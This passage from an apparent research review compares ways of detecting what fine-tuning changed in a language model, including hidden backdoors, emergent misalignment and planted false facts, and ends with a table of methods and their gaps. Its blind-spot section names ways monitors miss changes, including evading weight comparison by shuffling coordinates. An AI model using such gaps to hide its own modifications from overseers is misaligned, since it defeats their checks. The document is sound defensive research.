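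Kassem and colleagues claim a low rate of false positives, but they use that term for organisms on which a method finds nothing, which are false negatives. False positives in the usual sense were common, because in most organisms only the top one of the three features had a systematic effect. Their null test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature changed behaviour. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the true difference between identical models is zero at every token. Comparing two harmless fine-tunes would be a harder test.

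The new dictionary was not clearly better than the averaged activation difference at identifying what a model had been trained to do. The two methods scored about the same on misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the word game, and the average did better on the cat model. The comparison isn't exact, because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the average, which came from an agent that could question the models. Their dictionary also needs about 200 million tokens of training text, which by default included the fine-tuning data. They report that leaving those data out made no important difference to the results.

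*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another approach, which turns activation differences directly into sentences. The paper reports that this method can often recover the secret word in word-game models without a specially designed prompt or any output from the fine-tuned model. The study covers only the word game and emergent misalignment, and leaves broad or unknown training objectives to later work.

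### Remaining blind spots

A small weight change can have a large effect if later layers amplify it. Let s be some score of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and g the gradient of s with respect to the layer's output. For small changes, ΔW changes s by about g·ΔWx. Two changes of equal length can therefore differ a hundredfold in effect, and this difference can't be detected from ΔW and C alone. The rank-one adapter's output vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, which illustrates how much later layers can transform a change. One remedy is to weight ΔW on both sides and decompose G^½ΔW C^½, where G is the average of ggᵀ, but this requires choosing s, and so knowing which behaviour to look for. Comparing activations in a later layer is easier, because they already contain the amplified change.

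Changes spread over many layers are also hard to see in any one matrix. Suppose 64 matrices each write 0.1 units in a shared direction and 0.5 units in unrelated directions. In the residual stream, the shared parts add up to 6.4 units, while the unrelated parts typically add up to 0.5 × √64, or 4. Activation comparison near the end of the network would find the shared direction. An analyst can also find it from the weights by placing the ΔW matrices that write to the stream side by side and decomposing them as one wide matrix. With equally strong inputs, the shared direction then has a singular value of 0.1 × √64, or 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the others.

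Suppressing a few directions can leave much of a change in place. When Zhong and Raghunathan projected the flagged directions out of Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, its accuracy on biology questions rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. However, the setting they used also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. After the same treatment, the model trained to forget Harry Potter named the series again but attributed the books to R. L. Stine.

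Activation comparison misses changes that the weights make after the layer being compared. The averaged difference and Delta-Crosscoder both use a middle layer, so they would not detect the steering vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at the last layer, which mostly made answers begin with "To".

Weight comparison and activation comparison can both return a single direction for two behaviours. An SVD of the weight difference does this when the behaviours share an input or have nearly equal strengths, and averaging the activation differences does it whenever both behaviours are active in the same text. A learned dictionary can separate them only if they occur separately often enough in its training text.

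If only a checkpoint from before the right base model is available, ΔW also includes all the training in between. This may be less of a problem for activation comparison. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model, so the difference included all the chat training. For five false facts in two models, their agent did about as well as it had when the comparison used the chat model. But the narrow training came last and left a strong trace, so a broader fine-tune might not stand out as clearly.

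Subtracting one model's weights or activations from another's works only when the coordinates being compared are aligned. Shuffling the neurons inside an MLP makes ΔW meaningless but leaves the residual stream unchanged, so activation comparison still works. Shuffling the coordinates of the residual stream, consistently in every matrix, breaks both methods. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could evade their monitor by shuffling, though the unusually large norm of ΔW would reveal the shuffling. A crosscoder without the difference loss should still work, because it never subtracts one activation from the other. Kassem and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiralerspong and Bricken that used crosscoders to compare models with different architectures.

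### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what the analyst can access and whether the suspected behaviour is rare. *Diff Mining*'s comparison of output scores is the natural starting point when only next-token probabilities are available.

| Access | Question | Method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights, live traffic | Does this input activate something fine-tuning changed? | SVD of ΔW, then a range for each output direction | Behaviours that spread thinly over many directions |
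| Both models, any text | What was a narrow fine-tune about? | Average activation difference on the first tokens | Backdoors, and broad or mixed training |
| Both models, text typical of users | Which weight changes matter in normal use? | SVD of ΔW weighted by its inputs | Rare triggers |
| Both models, much text and computing power | Which separate changes did training make? | Crosscoder with a difference loss | Behaviours absent from the text, and changes in later layers |
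| Both models, prompts that produce the behaviour | Do these directions cause it? | Removing and isolating terms of ΔW, with controls | Other directions that can produce the same behaviour |
| Fine-tuned model and an earlier checkpoint | What did the last stage of training add? | Average activation difference from the earlier checkpoint | Broad training that leaves a weak trace |
| Models whose coordinates do not match | Which features does only one model use? | Crosscoder without a difference loss | Small changes |
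| Output scores only | What does the fine-tuned model favour? | Comparison of next-token scores | Behaviours that the prompts do not bring out |
| Thousands of fine-tunes with known changes | What is the change, in words? | Trained interpreter | Unfamiliar kinds of change, and false reports |
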